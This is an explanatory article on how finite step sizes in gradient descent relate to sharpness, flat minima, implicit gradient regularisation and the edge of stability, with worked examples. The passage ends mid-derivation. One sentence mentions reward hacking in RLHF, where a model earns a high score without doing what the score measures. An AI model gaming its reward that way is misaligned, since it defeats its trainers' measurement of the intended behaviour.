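# Finite step sizes, flat minima and generalisation in gradient descent

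## What are step size, sharpness and flat minima?

Gradient descent is the basic method for training neural networks. It adjusts the network's parameters in repeated steps, each one downhill on a measure of error. The steps have a finite size, which affects both the speed of training and the solution it reaches. Larger steps often lead to a different solution, typically a flat minimum, where small changes to the parameters change the error little. Many researchers suspect that flat minima also do better on new data, which would help explain why very large networks work as well as they do, but others have built counterexamples.

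### Training in steps

A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly the weights on the connections between its units. Together they form a list, w. For any w, the network computes a function from inputs to outputs, such as from images to labels, and the training loss L(w) is the average error of that function over the training data. A common choice of error is the squared difference between the network's output and the right answer. Zero loss then means that the network gets every training example exactly right.

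The gradient ∇L(w) is the list of slopes of the loss, one per parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent moves the other way:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η∇L(wₜ)

In this formula, t is the step number and η is the step size, usually called the learning rate in practice. Each step moves the parameters a distance of η times the length of the gradient, so even at a fixed η they move less where the loss is flatter. Plain gradient descent computes the gradient from all the data at every step. Most practical training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples instead.

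As the step size η shrinks towards zero and the number of steps grows to match, the path of gradient descent approaches a smooth curve called gradient flow, which obeys dw/dt = −∇L(w). Much theory concerns gradient flow because it is often easier to analyse (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). But real training takes finite steps, and it can end at a different point from gradient flow.

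### New data and overfitting

The purpose of reducing training loss is to get a network that does well on new data. The usual way to check this is to hold back some examples, called the test data, and measure the loss on them. The generalisation gap is the loss on new data minus the loss on the training data. A model overfits when it matches its training examples closely at the expense of new ones. Vardi illustrates this with points that lie on a cubic curve, plus a little random noise. A polynomial of degree eight passes closer to the points than a cubic does, but it does so by following the noise, and it predicts new points worse.

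Neural networks can generalise well even when they are flexible enough to memorise their training data, contrary to the traditional advice to use a model no more flexible than the data require. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. One network had 1,649,402 parameters, about 33 for every training image. Without any of the usual measures against overfitting, it classified all the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. When they replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network again, it still reached 100% on the training images but only 9.78% on the test images, about what random guessing would give.

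This network could memorise meaningless labels, yet it generalised well when the labels were real. Its size and architecture were the same in both runs, so they can't explain the difference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) still uses this result to argue that guarantees based on architecture alone are usually too weak to be informative, and that an explanation must also include something else, such as the data's structure or a bias in the training algorithm.

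### Why many minima tie

A network with more parameters than training examples has many parameter settings that give the lowest possible training loss. Suppose it has p parameters and n training examples, each labelled with a single number. Fitting one example exactly imposes one equation on the parameters, so fitting all of them imposes n equations. Each equation normally removes one dimension of freedom, leaving p − n dimensions of settings that fit the data exactly.

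Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved this count for networks whose output varies smoothly with their parameters. The set of zero-loss settings is either empty or a smooth surface of dimension p − n, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the labels. Cooper also proved that the set isn't empty for wide enough networks of a common type. When each label consists of q numbers, the dimension becomes p − qn, a version that *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) restates. By this formula, a smooth network as large as the one above, with ten outputs fitted exactly to 50,000 images, would have a solution surface of more than 1.1 million dimensions.

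Some of this abundance is redundancy. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes w but not the function. Networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, also have a rescaling symmetry. For example, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves the function unchanged. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, trace connected valleys of minima to such symmetries.

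But many minima with the same training loss compute different functions, which agree on the training examples but differ on other inputs. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed that test accuracy can depend heavily on which minimum training finds. They trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels from two starting points. One was an ordinary random setting, and the other was a network that had first learnt random labels for altered copies of the same images. Both runs reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was about 84.8% from the random start and 56.0% from the other.

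The training loss doesn't distinguish those two networks, so the outcome depended on where the optimiser started and how it moved. Explicit measures can affect how it moves. When Liu and colleagues added randomly altered training images and a penalty on large weights, test accuracy was about 94% from either start. The optimiser's path also depends on any tendencies it has without such measures, which the literature calls its implicit bias. This bias may include a tendency towards flat minima.

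### Curvature

The slope of the loss is zero at every minimum, so slopes can't tell one minimum from another. Curvature can. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of L: the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j moves. Near a minimum w*, a small displacement δ changes the loss by an amount that depends on H alone, to a good approximation:

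L(w* + δ) ≈ L(w*) + ½ δᵀHδ

With two parameters, the loss can be pictured as height above a plane. Near a minimum, the surface is a bowl, usually with oval contours. The Hessian's two eigenvectors point along the long and short axes of the oval, and their eigenvalues are the curvatures along those axes. Moving a distance s from the minimum along an axis with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λs². If the eigenvalues are 100 and 1, the contours are ten times as long as they are wide. If the smaller eigenvalue is 0, the bowl becomes a valley with a level floor, and a short move along the floor barely changes the loss.

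The Hessian of a network with p parameters has p eigenvalues, none of them negative at a minimum. Sharpness is the largest eigenvalue, as defined in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024). At a minimum, it determines how much the loss rises under the worst small change to the weights of a given length. The Hessian trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and it determines the average rise under small random changes. Adding independent noise with mean zero and variance σ² to every weight raises the expected loss by about ½σ² times the trace. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) uses the trace as its measure of flatness partly for this reason.

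Sharpness and trace can rank minima in opposite orders. A minimum with one eigenvalue of 100 and the rest zero has a sharpness of 100 and a trace of 100. Another with a thousand eigenvalues of 1 and the rest zero has a sharpness of 1 and a trace of 1,000. Which one is flatter depends on the measure. Some authors use neither measure. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren, 2025) requires the training loss to stay at exactly zero within some fixed distance of the minimum, which is a far stricter condition.

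Huang and Deng report that the Hessians of real networks tend to have a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. This fits Cooper's result that, under a technical condition, the Hessian at a minimum has n positive eigenvalues and p − n zero eigenvalues. The zero eigenvalues correspond to directions along the solution surface. Finding even the largest eigenvalue of a big model takes a lot of computation. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) note that most studies have stopped at around 10 million parameters. They reached 7 billion by using a substitute measure, a curvature inferred from the smallest step size that would increase the loss on the next step.

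### A model with two weights

All of this is visible in a model small enough to work out by hand, which Barrett and Dherin (2021), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, used in their study of finite steps. The model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, f(x) = abx. Give it a single training example, x = 1 with label y = 1. The loss is

L(a, b) = (1 − ab)²/2

There are two parameters and one data point, so by the count above, the minima should form a one-dimensional set. They form the hyperbola ab = 1, which has one branch where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

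The Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 2ab − 1 in the other two entries. On the curve ab = 1, the off-diagonal entries equal 1, so the determinant is a²b² − 1 = 0. One eigenvalue is therefore zero, and the other equals the trace, a² + b². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where ab is constant, and a² + b² corresponds to the direction perpendicular to it. In this model, sharpness therefore equals the trace at every minimum.

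That number is 2 at (1, 1) and 9 + 1/9, or about 9.11, at (3, 1/3). The table includes two more minima and shows the loss after moving 0.1 perpendicular to the curve, in the direction that increases ab.

| Minimum (a, b) | Sharpness a² + b² | Loss after the nudge |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.011 |
| (2, 1/2) | 4.25 | 0.022 |
| (3, 1/3) | 9.11 | 0.046 |
| (10, 1/10) | 100.01 | 0.500 |

No minimum has a sharpness below 2, because a² + b² is never less than 2ab. The flattest minima are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the two weights are equal. Sharpness has no upper limit, because multiplying a by a large enough factor and dividing b by the same factor gives a minimum as sharp as one likes.

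The formula extends beyond squared error. Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, shows that for any smooth loss that depends on the weights only through their product, the sharpness at a minimum is a² + b² times the curvature of the loss with respect to that product. *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023) gives the formula for longer chains of weights. When the product of the weights is 1, the sharpness is the sum of 1/wᵢ² over all the weights, so one very small weight is enough to make a minimum sharp.

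Every row of the table describes the same function, f(x) = x, so the four settings give identical predictions on every input, even though the last is fifty times as sharp as the first.

### Three claims that come apart

Discussions of flat minima often run three claims together:

1. Gradient descent with larger steps tends to end at flatter minima.
2. At a flatter minimum, noise in the weights raises the training loss less.
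3. Networks at flatter minima do better on new data.

Barrett and Dherin list all three as separate predictions of their theory. They base the link between flatness and test accuracy on earlier observations that the two go together, rather than deriving it. The idea that flat minima generalise better goes back at least to 1997, when Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued for it from description length.

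Any of the claims can hold while the others fail. With step size η, gradient descent generally can't settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, so larger steps limit sharpness, but that limit doesn't depend on test data. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks to the same training loss at many different step sizes. Above a critical step size, larger steps generally gave flatter solutions with larger weights. In some of their settings, test error followed a U-shaped curve, lowest at an intermediate step size. Steps larger than this gave even flatter solutions but higher test error. Limiting the largest Hessian eigenvalue also doesn't guarantee tolerance to random noise in the weights, because thousands of moderate eigenvalues can add up to a large trace.

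Tolerance to small noise depends only on the shape of the loss around the minimum, not on how the weights got there. Setting a = b = 1 by hand, with no training, gives exactly the same tolerance as reaching that point by gradient descent.

A network can also tolerate noise in its weights without generalising well. Harwani (2026) gives an example in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*. The inputs are strings of +1s and −1s, and the right answer is the product of the first two entries. One network has a separate hidden unit for each training example and outputs zero on everything else. The other has a unit for each possible pattern of the first few entries and is right on every input. Both fit the training data perfectly, and their Hessians have the same trace, so a little random noise in the weights raises their loss equally on average. Schliserman and colleagues go further and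 construct a problem in which a minimum that is flat in their strict sense does badly on new data, while a sharp minimum generalises optimally.

Flat minima might also do well on new data for some reason unrelated to step size or noise. Matveev and colleagues point out that in certain matrix problems, the flattest solutions lie close to the simplest ones by a standard measure of simplicity, and simplicity may be what really helps. Wen and colleagues studied a small network with a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the activity of a layer. Some of the network's flattest minima fail on new data, but a training method designed to reduce sharpness still found solutions that generalise, so reducing sharpness can't be the whole explanation for that method's success.

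## How do finite steps change the path of gradient descent?

Gradient flow and gradient descent can start from the same weights and end at different minima, partly because each step of gradient descent deviates slightly from the flow. Numerical analysts have long known how to calculate this kind of deviation. Barrett and Dherin calculated it for gradient descent and found that it acts like a penalty on steep slopes, added to the training loss. They named this effect implicit gradient regularisation. Regularisation is anything that favours some solutions over others beyond how well they fit the data, and "implicit" means that nobody wrote the penalty into the loss. The formula is correct for small enough steps, but later experiments suggest that it explains rather little of what plain gradient descent does to real networks.

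### Matching a flow to a step

Write g for the gradient and H for the Hessian at the start of a step. Gradient descent moves the weights by −ηg, in a straight line. Gradient flow, run for a time η, sets off in the same direction, but the gradient changes as the weights move. After a short time s the weights have moved by about −sg, so the gradient has become about g − sHg. Adding up the motion from s = 0 to s = η gives

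w(η) = w − ηg + (η²/2)Hg + O(η³)

where O(η³) stands for terms that shrink at least as fast as η³ when η is small. The gradient descent step has no term in η², so after one step the two methods are about (η²/2)Hg apart.

The standard way to handle such a gap is backward error analysis, which stems from James Wilkinson's work on numerical linear algebra around 1960. Instead of measuring how far gradient descent strays from gradient flow, one looks for a slightly different flow that passes closer to where gradient descent actually goes. Suppose that flow is

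dw/dt = −∇L(w) + ηc(w)

with c still to be found. Over a time η, the new term moves the weights by a further η²c, so the flow ends at w − ηg + η²(c + ½Hg) + O(η³). This agrees with the gradient descent step up to and including η² if c = −½Hg.

Conveniently, this correction is itself a gradient. By the chain rule, the gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2Hg, so −½Hg equals −¼∇‖∇L‖². The corrected flow is therefore ordinary gradient flow on a modified loss:

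L̃(w) = L(w) + (η/4)‖∇L(w)‖²

One step of gradient descent lands within order η³ of this flow and within order η² of gradient flow on L. A given training time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so if nothing amplifies the errors, they build up to order η² for this flow and order η for gradient flow on L.

We can check this on the one-parameter quadratic loss L = ½λw², where λ is the curvature. Starting from w = 1, one step of gradient descent with step size η moves w to 1 − ηλ. In time η, gradient flow reaches exp(−ηλ) and the modified flow reaches exp(−ηλ − η²λ²/2).

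| ηλ | Gradient descent | Gradient flow | Modified flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.900 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 0.2 | 0.800 | 0.819 | 0.803 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.368 | 0.223 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.082 | 0.004 |

In the first two rows, the modified flow matches gradient descent much more closely than gradient flow does. Halving the step size from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts the modified flow's error by a factor of nearly 8 and gradient flow's by nearly 4, as expected for errors of order η³ and η².

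The modified flow no longer matches gradient descent when steps are large. Once ηλ exceeds 1, gradient descent jumps over the minimum to the other side. A flow along a line can't do that, because it would have to pass through the minimum, where it stops. Adding more correction terms doesn't help, because for this bowl the full series, ηλ + (ηλ)²/2 + (ηλ)³/3 + ..., converges only when ηλ is below 1. When ηλ is above 2, gradient descent moves further from the minimum at every step, while the modified flow approaches it faster as ηλ grows.

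### Slope, curvature and the limits of the penalty

The penalty applies to the slope of the loss and flatness concerns its curvature, but the two are related in the bowl. The slope at w is λw, so the squared slope is λ²w², which equals 2λL. At a given height above the minimum, a sharper bowl therefore has steeper walls, and the penalty is proportional to λ.

Barrett and Dherin argue that this local bias towards gentle slopes adds up over a training run, so that gradient descent tends to end at flatter minima. They acknowledge that this prediction fails for some losses, such as one shaped like a Mexican hat, whose minima form a ring and are all equally flat.

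At a minimum the gradient is zero, so both the penalty and its pull on the weights vanish. Barrett and Dherin prove that every local minimum of L is also a local minimum of L̃. They also prove that a loss that is never negative has exactly the same zero-loss solutions before and after the modification. Once gradient descent has settled on the floor of a valley, then, the penalty can't push it along the floor towards a flatter spot. Any effect on the final weights has to come earlier, on the way down, and Barrett and Dherin expect it to matter most at the start of training. (The minibatch version of the penalty does not vanish on the valley floor, as Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning the identity*, because the gradients of individual batches stay non-zero there.)

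For the same reason, implicit gradient regularisation doesn't help gradient descent escape a bad local minimum. As long as the steps are small enough to stay close to the modified flow, the weights stay in their current basin. People sometimes say that large steps bounce the weights out of poor minima, but that would be a different mechanism, outside the range where this formula applies.

A standard theorem guarantees a good approximation for step sizes below CR/M, where M is an upper limit on the size of the gradient within a distance R of the starting point, and C is a constant that depends only on the numerical method. This guarantee allows the number of correction terms to be chosen to suit the step size. The first term is enough on its own in a narrower range. Barrett and Dherin did not calculate that range, and they describe doing so as difficult in general. They rely on experiments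 to argue that it overlaps substantially with the step sizes people use.

### Two weights, step by step

The two-weight model f(x) = abx, with its minima along ab = 1 and a sharpness of a² + b² at each, shows the effect in exact numbers. Write r for the error 1 − ab, so that the loss L is r²/2. The gradient has entries −br and −ar, so its squared length is (a² + b²)r², or 2(a² + b²)L. The modified loss is therefore

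L̃ = L × (1 + (η/2)(a² + b²))

and the penalty is smallest, for a given loss, where the weights are small.

We can find which minimum each method reaches by tracking a² − b², the imbalance between the weights. Under gradient flow, da/dt = br and db/dt = ar, so the imbalance changes at a rate of 2abr − 2abr = 0. Gradient flow therefore conserves the imbalance exactly, and the starting point alone determines which minimum it reaches.

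One gradient descent step replaces a by a + ηbr and b by b + ηar. Squaring and subtracting, the terms in η cancel as before, but the terms in η² do not:

new a² − b² = (1 − η²r²) × old a² − b²

Gradient flow follows a curve that bends away from the origin. A gradient descent step moves straight along the tangent, so it lands slightly inside the curve, nearer to the line a = b (or a = −b).

Suppose gradient descent starts at (a, b) = (3, 1) with η = 0.1, so ab is 3 and r is −2. The first step goes to (2.8, 0.4) and multiplies the imbalance by 1 − 0.01 × 4 = 0.96, reducing it from 8 to 7.84 − 0.16 = 7.68. Now ab is 1.12 and r is only −0.12, so the next step multiplies the imbalance by 0.99986. Later steps change it even less, so almost all of the reduction comes from the first step.

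At the end, ab = 1, so the sharpness a² + b² equals √((a² − b²)² + 4). The table compares the three paths from (3, 1).

| Path | End point (a, b) | Imbalance at the end | Sharpness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | (2.85, 0.351) | 8 | 8.25 |
| Modified flow, η = 0.1 | (2.83, 0.353) | 7.88 | 8.13 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | (2.79, 0.358) | 7.68 | 7.94 |

Gradient descent finds a minimum about 4% flatter than gradient flow does, but still far from the flattest possible value of 2. The modified flow accounts for little more than a third of the difference, because the step is large (η times the sharpness is close to 1) and the neglected terms matter. The correction is more accurate for smaller steps, but its effect is also smaller. With η = 0.01, the imbalance falls by only about 0.2%, and the modified flow captures about nine-tenths of that.

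All three end points give the same function, f(x) = x, so they make the same predictions on new data, whatever effect the larger step had on sharpness. Barrett and Dherin report a slightly lower test error in this model when they add a stronger gradient penalty, but that difference can only come from runs that stopped a little short of a minimum.

### A theorem for shallow linear networks

*Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow* (Beneventano and Woodworth, 2025) extends the calculation to a layer of d hidden units, still with one input and one output. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight aᵢ and an outgoing weight bᵢ, so the network computes f(x) = (a₁b₁ + … + a_d b_d)x. The target is a fixed slope Φ. Gradient flow conserves each unit's imbalance, aᵢ² − bᵢ², while each gradient descent step multiplies every imbalance by 1 − η²e², where e is the current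 error in the slope.

Their theorem bounds the result from both sides. The step size must be less than 1/(2|e₀|) and less than 2/√(λ₀² + 4Φ²), where e₀ is the initial error and λ₀ is the initial sum of the squared weights. Then each imbalance ends up

- smaller than its initial value times exp(−η²Σe²), where the sum runs over all steps, and
- larger than its initial value times exp(−√η e₀²/Φ).

The imbalances always shrink but never reach zero. The theorem applies to the example above because the step size used there satisfies both limits, which are 0.25 and about 0.196 for (3, 1).

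The sum Σe² is large when the error takes many steps to die away, so slow training reduces the imbalance more. A smaller imbalance can also slow training, because it can let the weights pass closer to the origin, where the gradient is small. This model therefore has a trade-off between fast convergence and a flat end point. Larger steps don't always reduce the imbalance. If η exceeds √2/|e|, the factor 1 − η²e² is below −1, and the imbalance grows in that step.

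Plain gradient descent stops reducing the imbalance because its steps get shorter as the error goes to zero. Josz (2026), in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*, studied normalised gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its length so that the distance moved depends only on a schedule fixed in advance, not on the error. On the two-weight loss, the weights then keep crossing the valley, and each crossing reduces the imbalance a little. Josz proved that with a small enough initial step and a slow enough decline in step length, the method converges to one of the two flattest minima, (1, 1) or (−1, −1), from almost every starting point.

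### Gradient size and test accuracy in real networks

Barrett and Dherin tested their predictions on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with 50 to 1,600 units per layer, using seven step sizes from 0.0005 to 0.5. For every network that fitted the training data exactly, they recorded the test accuracy and the mean squared gradient, which is ‖∇L‖² divided by the number of parameters. Networks that were larger or trained with larger steps had smaller mean squared gradients and higher test accuracy, though accuracy only ranged from roughly 97.4% to 98.8%. Noise in the weights also did less damage to networks trained with larger steps.

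The effect of step size on the gradient fits the theory, but the effect of network size is harder to interpret. Barrett and Dherin write the penalty as the mean squared gradient times ηp/4, where p is the number of parameters, and conclude that bigger networks get stronger regularisation. But p cancels in the product, which is just (η/4)‖∇L‖². From the narrowest network to the widest, p rises from 49,960 to 11,518,410, so if the length of the gradient stayed the same, dividing by p would alone reduce the mean squared gradient by a factor of 230. Barrett and Dherin defend their convention by pointing out that test accuracy rises with ηp/4. But accuracy rose with both network size and step size in these experiments, so it was bound to rise with their product.

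Choosing when to compare the networks is also difficult. Gradients shrink as training goes on, and after a fixed number of steps, a network with a larger step size is further along in training. According to the theory, it is fairer to give every network the same total training time, counted as η times the number of steps, but the choice of time is still arbitrary. For their main comparison, Barrett and Dherin took each network at its highest test accuracy, because that is the most useful point in practice. But this uses the same test data to select and evaluate each checkpoint, and it compares networks at different stages of training. The other two stopping rules gave the same pattern for the ratio of gradient size to loss, so at least that pattern doesn't depend on which of the three rules is used.

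In *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) repeated the MNIST comparison with a cleaner selection rule and found the same broad relationships. They picked each checkpoint by its accuracy on separate validation data and kept the test data for the final measurement. Their networks had the same range of widths and step sizes but used the smooth tanh function instead of ReLU, because the penalty's gradient involves second derivatives and a ReLU network has kinks. They also required only 90% training accuracy instead of a perfect fit.

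They mainly wanted to measure the coefficient η/4 instead of assuming it. They took one full-batch gradient descent step from a trained network and compared it with gradient flow over the same time η. By the derivation above, the gap between the two, divided by η, should be close to (η/2)Hg. They repeated this comparison at five successive steps, calculated Hg separately each time, and found the coefficient that best fitted the gaps. They computed gradient flow with a fourth-order Runge–Kutta method because gradient descent with tiny steps is much less accurate and would have introduced a small amount of the error they were trying to measure.

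The estimates recovered the theoretical coefficient. Rudoler and colleagues treat this as a calibration of their method against a known answer, and say explicitly that it does not prove the penalty explains test accuracy. That seems right, because the Taylor expansion practically guarantees the coefficient over a single short step, and a correct formula for one step does not establish how much the correction matters after thousands of steps.

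### Following the whole trajectory

Cohen and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 1,000 images from four CIFAR-10 classes, using full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.01. They also ran gradient flow on the original loss, with and without the penalty, and tracked the distance between each flow's weights and those of gradient descent.

While the sharpness was below 2/η, the penalised flow stayed visibly closer to gradient descent than ordinary gradient flow did, as the theory predicts. But ordinary gradient flow was already close, so there was little error to correct.

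When the sharpness reached 2/η, the weights began to oscillate, a regime called the edge of stability. From then on, both flows drifted steadily away from gradient descent, and the penalty made no useful difference. By this measure, most of the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow comes from the oscillations, which the derivation does not cover. The one-parameter bowl shows why the modified flow drifts away. When η times the curvature is near 2, gradient descent jumps from one side of the bowl to the other, while the modified flow moves smoothly to the bottom.

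Cohen and colleagues usually started their comparisons after 10 to 15 ordinary steps, so they may have missed a larger effect of the penalty in those first steps, when gradients can be large. They mention this possibility but expect the effect to be negligible in the long run. They also say the penalty may matter when training uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next and strengthens the penalty's effect. Many practical optimisers use momentum, so the result for plain gradient descent may not apply to them.

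### Adding the penalty on purpose

If the implicit penalty is weak, explicit gradient regularisation adds a stronger version to the loss and trains on L + μ‖∇L‖², with μ chosen freely. The penalty's gradient is 2μHg, where H is the Hessian and g is the gradient of L. Computing it doesn't require the full Hessian, because Hg is approximately the difference between the gradients at w + εg and at w, divided by the small number ε. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) treats such penalties as closely related to sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that lowers the loss at a nearby, worse setting of the weights.

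Changing the step size changes many things at once, so a link between large steps and high test accuracy doesn't show that the penalty is the cause. Adding the penalty explicitly to the loss seems to isolate its effect. Barrett and Dherin did this as a control experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the explicit penalty raised test accuracy by more than 12 percentage points. They called this an initial demonstration, and it is by far the largest effect on test accuracy in their study.

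Cohen and colleagues found a flaw in this kind of control. An explicit penalty also changes the sharpness at which training becomes unstable. Take the bowl ½λw² again and add the penalty (τ/4)‖∇L‖², which imitates the implicit effect of a step size τ. A gradient descent step with the actual step size η now multiplies w by

1 − ηλ − ½ητλ²

Without the penalty, the steps grow without limit once λ exceeds 2/η. With it, they do so once ηλ + ½ητλ² exceeds 2, which happens when

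λ > (√(1 + 4τ/η) − 1)/τ

This threshold is always lower than 2/η. In their test, with η = 0.01 and τ = 0.04, the formula gives a threshold of about 78, compared with 200 without the penalty. When they trained the convolutional network on the penalised loss, its sharpness levelled off at about 78.

So the explicit penalty adds the intended preference for gentle slopes, but it also forces gradient descent into much flatter regions by making sharper ones unstable. Either effect could cause an improvement in test accuracy. Cohen and colleagues raise this problem for earlier reports that full-batch training with an explicit gradient penalty can match the test performance of minibatch training. The same problem applies to the gain on ResNet-18, so we can't conclude from it that the implicit penalty improves generalisation.

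The ambiguity matters less to someone who only wants a useful training method. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses an explicit gradient penalty to reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Even then, results may depend on details of the loss. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* traces much of the success or failure of gradient penalties to a part of the Hessian that researchers often ignore.

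One could separate the two effects by following the penalised flow in steps small enough to avoid instability. Cohen and colleagues hypothesise that the improvement in test performance would then disappear, because the penalty alone barely changes the path.

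## Why does gradient descent avoid regions too sharp for its step size?

Gradient descent can't settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. Near such a minimum, each step jumps across the valley and lands further up the opposite side. On a quadratic loss, the weights would keep moving outwards forever. In neural networks they usually don't diverge, because jumping back and forth also shifts them towards flatter parts of the valley. This mechanism is separate from the gradient penalty.

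### A single bowl

Take the one-parameter bowl again, now writing S for its curvature, so that L = ½Sw². One step of gradient descent goes from w to

w − ηSw = (1 − ηS)w

Each step multiplies w's displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηS. When S is below 1/η, this factor lies between 0 and 1, and w moves down one side of the bowl. When S is between 1/η and 2/η, the factor is between −1 and 0, so w jumps to the other side but lands closer to the minimum. At S = 2/η the factor is −1, and w jumps back and forth between two points at the same distance from the minimum. When S is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, and each jump lands further away than the last.

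With η = 0.01 the limit is 200. The table gives the distance from the minimum after 10 and 100 steps, starting from a distance of 1.

| Curvature S | Factor 1 − ηS | After 10 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | −0.5 | 0.001 | practically 0 |
| 190 | −0.9 | 0.35 | 0.00003 |
| 199 | −0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 200 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 201 | −1.01 | 1.10 | 2.7 |
| 210 | −1.1 | 2.6 | about 13,800 |

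Just above the limit, the distance grows slowly at first. At a curvature of 201, it takes about 70 steps to double. A network can therefore cross the limit and keep training for a while before any effect is visible.

### Many dimensions and stable minima

Near a minimum w* of a loss with many parameters, the gradient is approximately Hδ, where δ = w − w* is the displacement and H is the Hessian at w*. A step of size η therefore changes δ to (I − ηH)δ, where I is the identity matrix. This multiplies the displacement along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ, so the displacement along each eigenvector evolves independently, as it would in a one-dimensional quadratic bowl.

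Suppose η is 0.01 and the eigenvalues are 210, 1 and 0. The displacement grows by 10% per step along the first eigenvector and shrinks by 1% along the second. It stays the same along the third, which follows the valley floor. The growth soon dominates unless the displacement along the first eigenvector starts at exactly zero, which has probability zero for a random starting point.

Gradient descent becomes unstable if even one Hessian eigenvalue exceeds the limit, but any number of eigenvalues can be just below it, so the trace of the Hessian can still be large.

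A stable minimum is one that gradient descent at a given step size stays near once it is near, which requires a sharpness of at most 2/η. Whether a minimum is stable depends on the step size. In the two-weight model f(x) = abx, the minimum at (3, 1/3) has a sharpness of 9.11. It is stable at η = 0.2, where the limit is 10, and unstable at η = 0.25, where the limit is 8. (Minibatch training has a different condition.)

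Instability doesn't always lead to divergence, because real losses are only approximately quadratic. In *Rod Flow*, Regis and Chewi (2026) analysed the loss ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴, a bowl whose walls are less steep than a quadratic's further out. With S = 210, Q = 10 and a step size of η = 0.01, each step close to the minimum increases the distance from it by 10%. At w = 1 the slope is 210 − 10 = 200, so the step has length 0.01 × 200 = 2 and lands on w = −1, and the next step returns to 1. Starting near the minimum, gradient descent approaches this two-step cycle instead of settling at the minimum or diverging.

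### What happens in a neural network

Textbook convergence proofs assume that the sharpness stays below 2/η along the whole path, which guarantees that the loss falls at every step. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen, Simran Kaur and three colleagues reported that neural network training routinely violates this assumption. In full-batch training at a fixed step size, the sharpness climbed to 2/η and then hovered around it, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but kept falling over longer periods. Cohen and his colleagues named this regime the edge of stability. The climb that leads to it is called progressive sharpening.

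Cohen and colleagues examine one such run in their later paper on central flows. They trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on part of CIFAR-10 with squared error and η = 0.01. The sharpness rose steadily and reached 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then began to oscillate along the top eigenvector of the Hessian in growing jumps, as the quadratic calculation predicts. The jumps soon became large enough to increase the loss.

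On a quadratic loss, the weights would have diverged. Instead, the sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, and the oscillation shrank. Progressive sharpening then raised the sharpness again, and the cycle repeated. At around step 3,600, a second eigenvalue reached 200, and from then on the weights oscillated along two eigenvectors at once.

### How oscillation reduces sharpness

In 2023, Alex Damian, Eshaan Nichani and Jason Lee explained the sudden drop. A quadratic approximation treats the curvature as constant, so it can't describe a change in sharpness. They extended the Taylor expansion of the loss to third order, the lowest order that includes changes in curvature.

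A valley with two coordinates shows the idea. Let v be the position along the valley and x the position across it, and let the loss be

L = f(v) + ½S(v)x²

Here f(v) is the height of the floor, and S(v) is the curvature of the cross-section, which varies along the valley. The slope in the v direction is f′(v) + ½S′(v)x². The second term is zero on the floor, and if the valley gets narrower as v increases, it is positive on both walls. A gradient descent step from either wall therefore moves the weights a little towards the wider part of the valley.

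The same thing happens in a network. Let w̄ be the centre of the oscillation, u the top eigenvector of the Hessian (with length 1) and x the current displacement along it. The gradient at the actual weights is

∇L(w̄ + xu) = ∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w̄) + O(x³)

where S is now the sharpness and ∇S the direction in which it rises fastest. The first term gives ordinary descent. The second term changes sign whenever x does, so it produces the jumps across the valley and cancels out over time. The third term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides and its effect accumulates. A step of size η along the negative gradient thus includes a step of size ηx²/2 down the gradient of the sharpness.

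This push grows with the square of x, so an oscillation ten times as large reduces the sharpness a hundred times as fast, which is why the drop is so abrupt. Damian and colleagues called the process self-stabilisation.

It can be written as a pair of equations. Now let x be the size of the oscillation, ignoring its sign, and measure time in steps:

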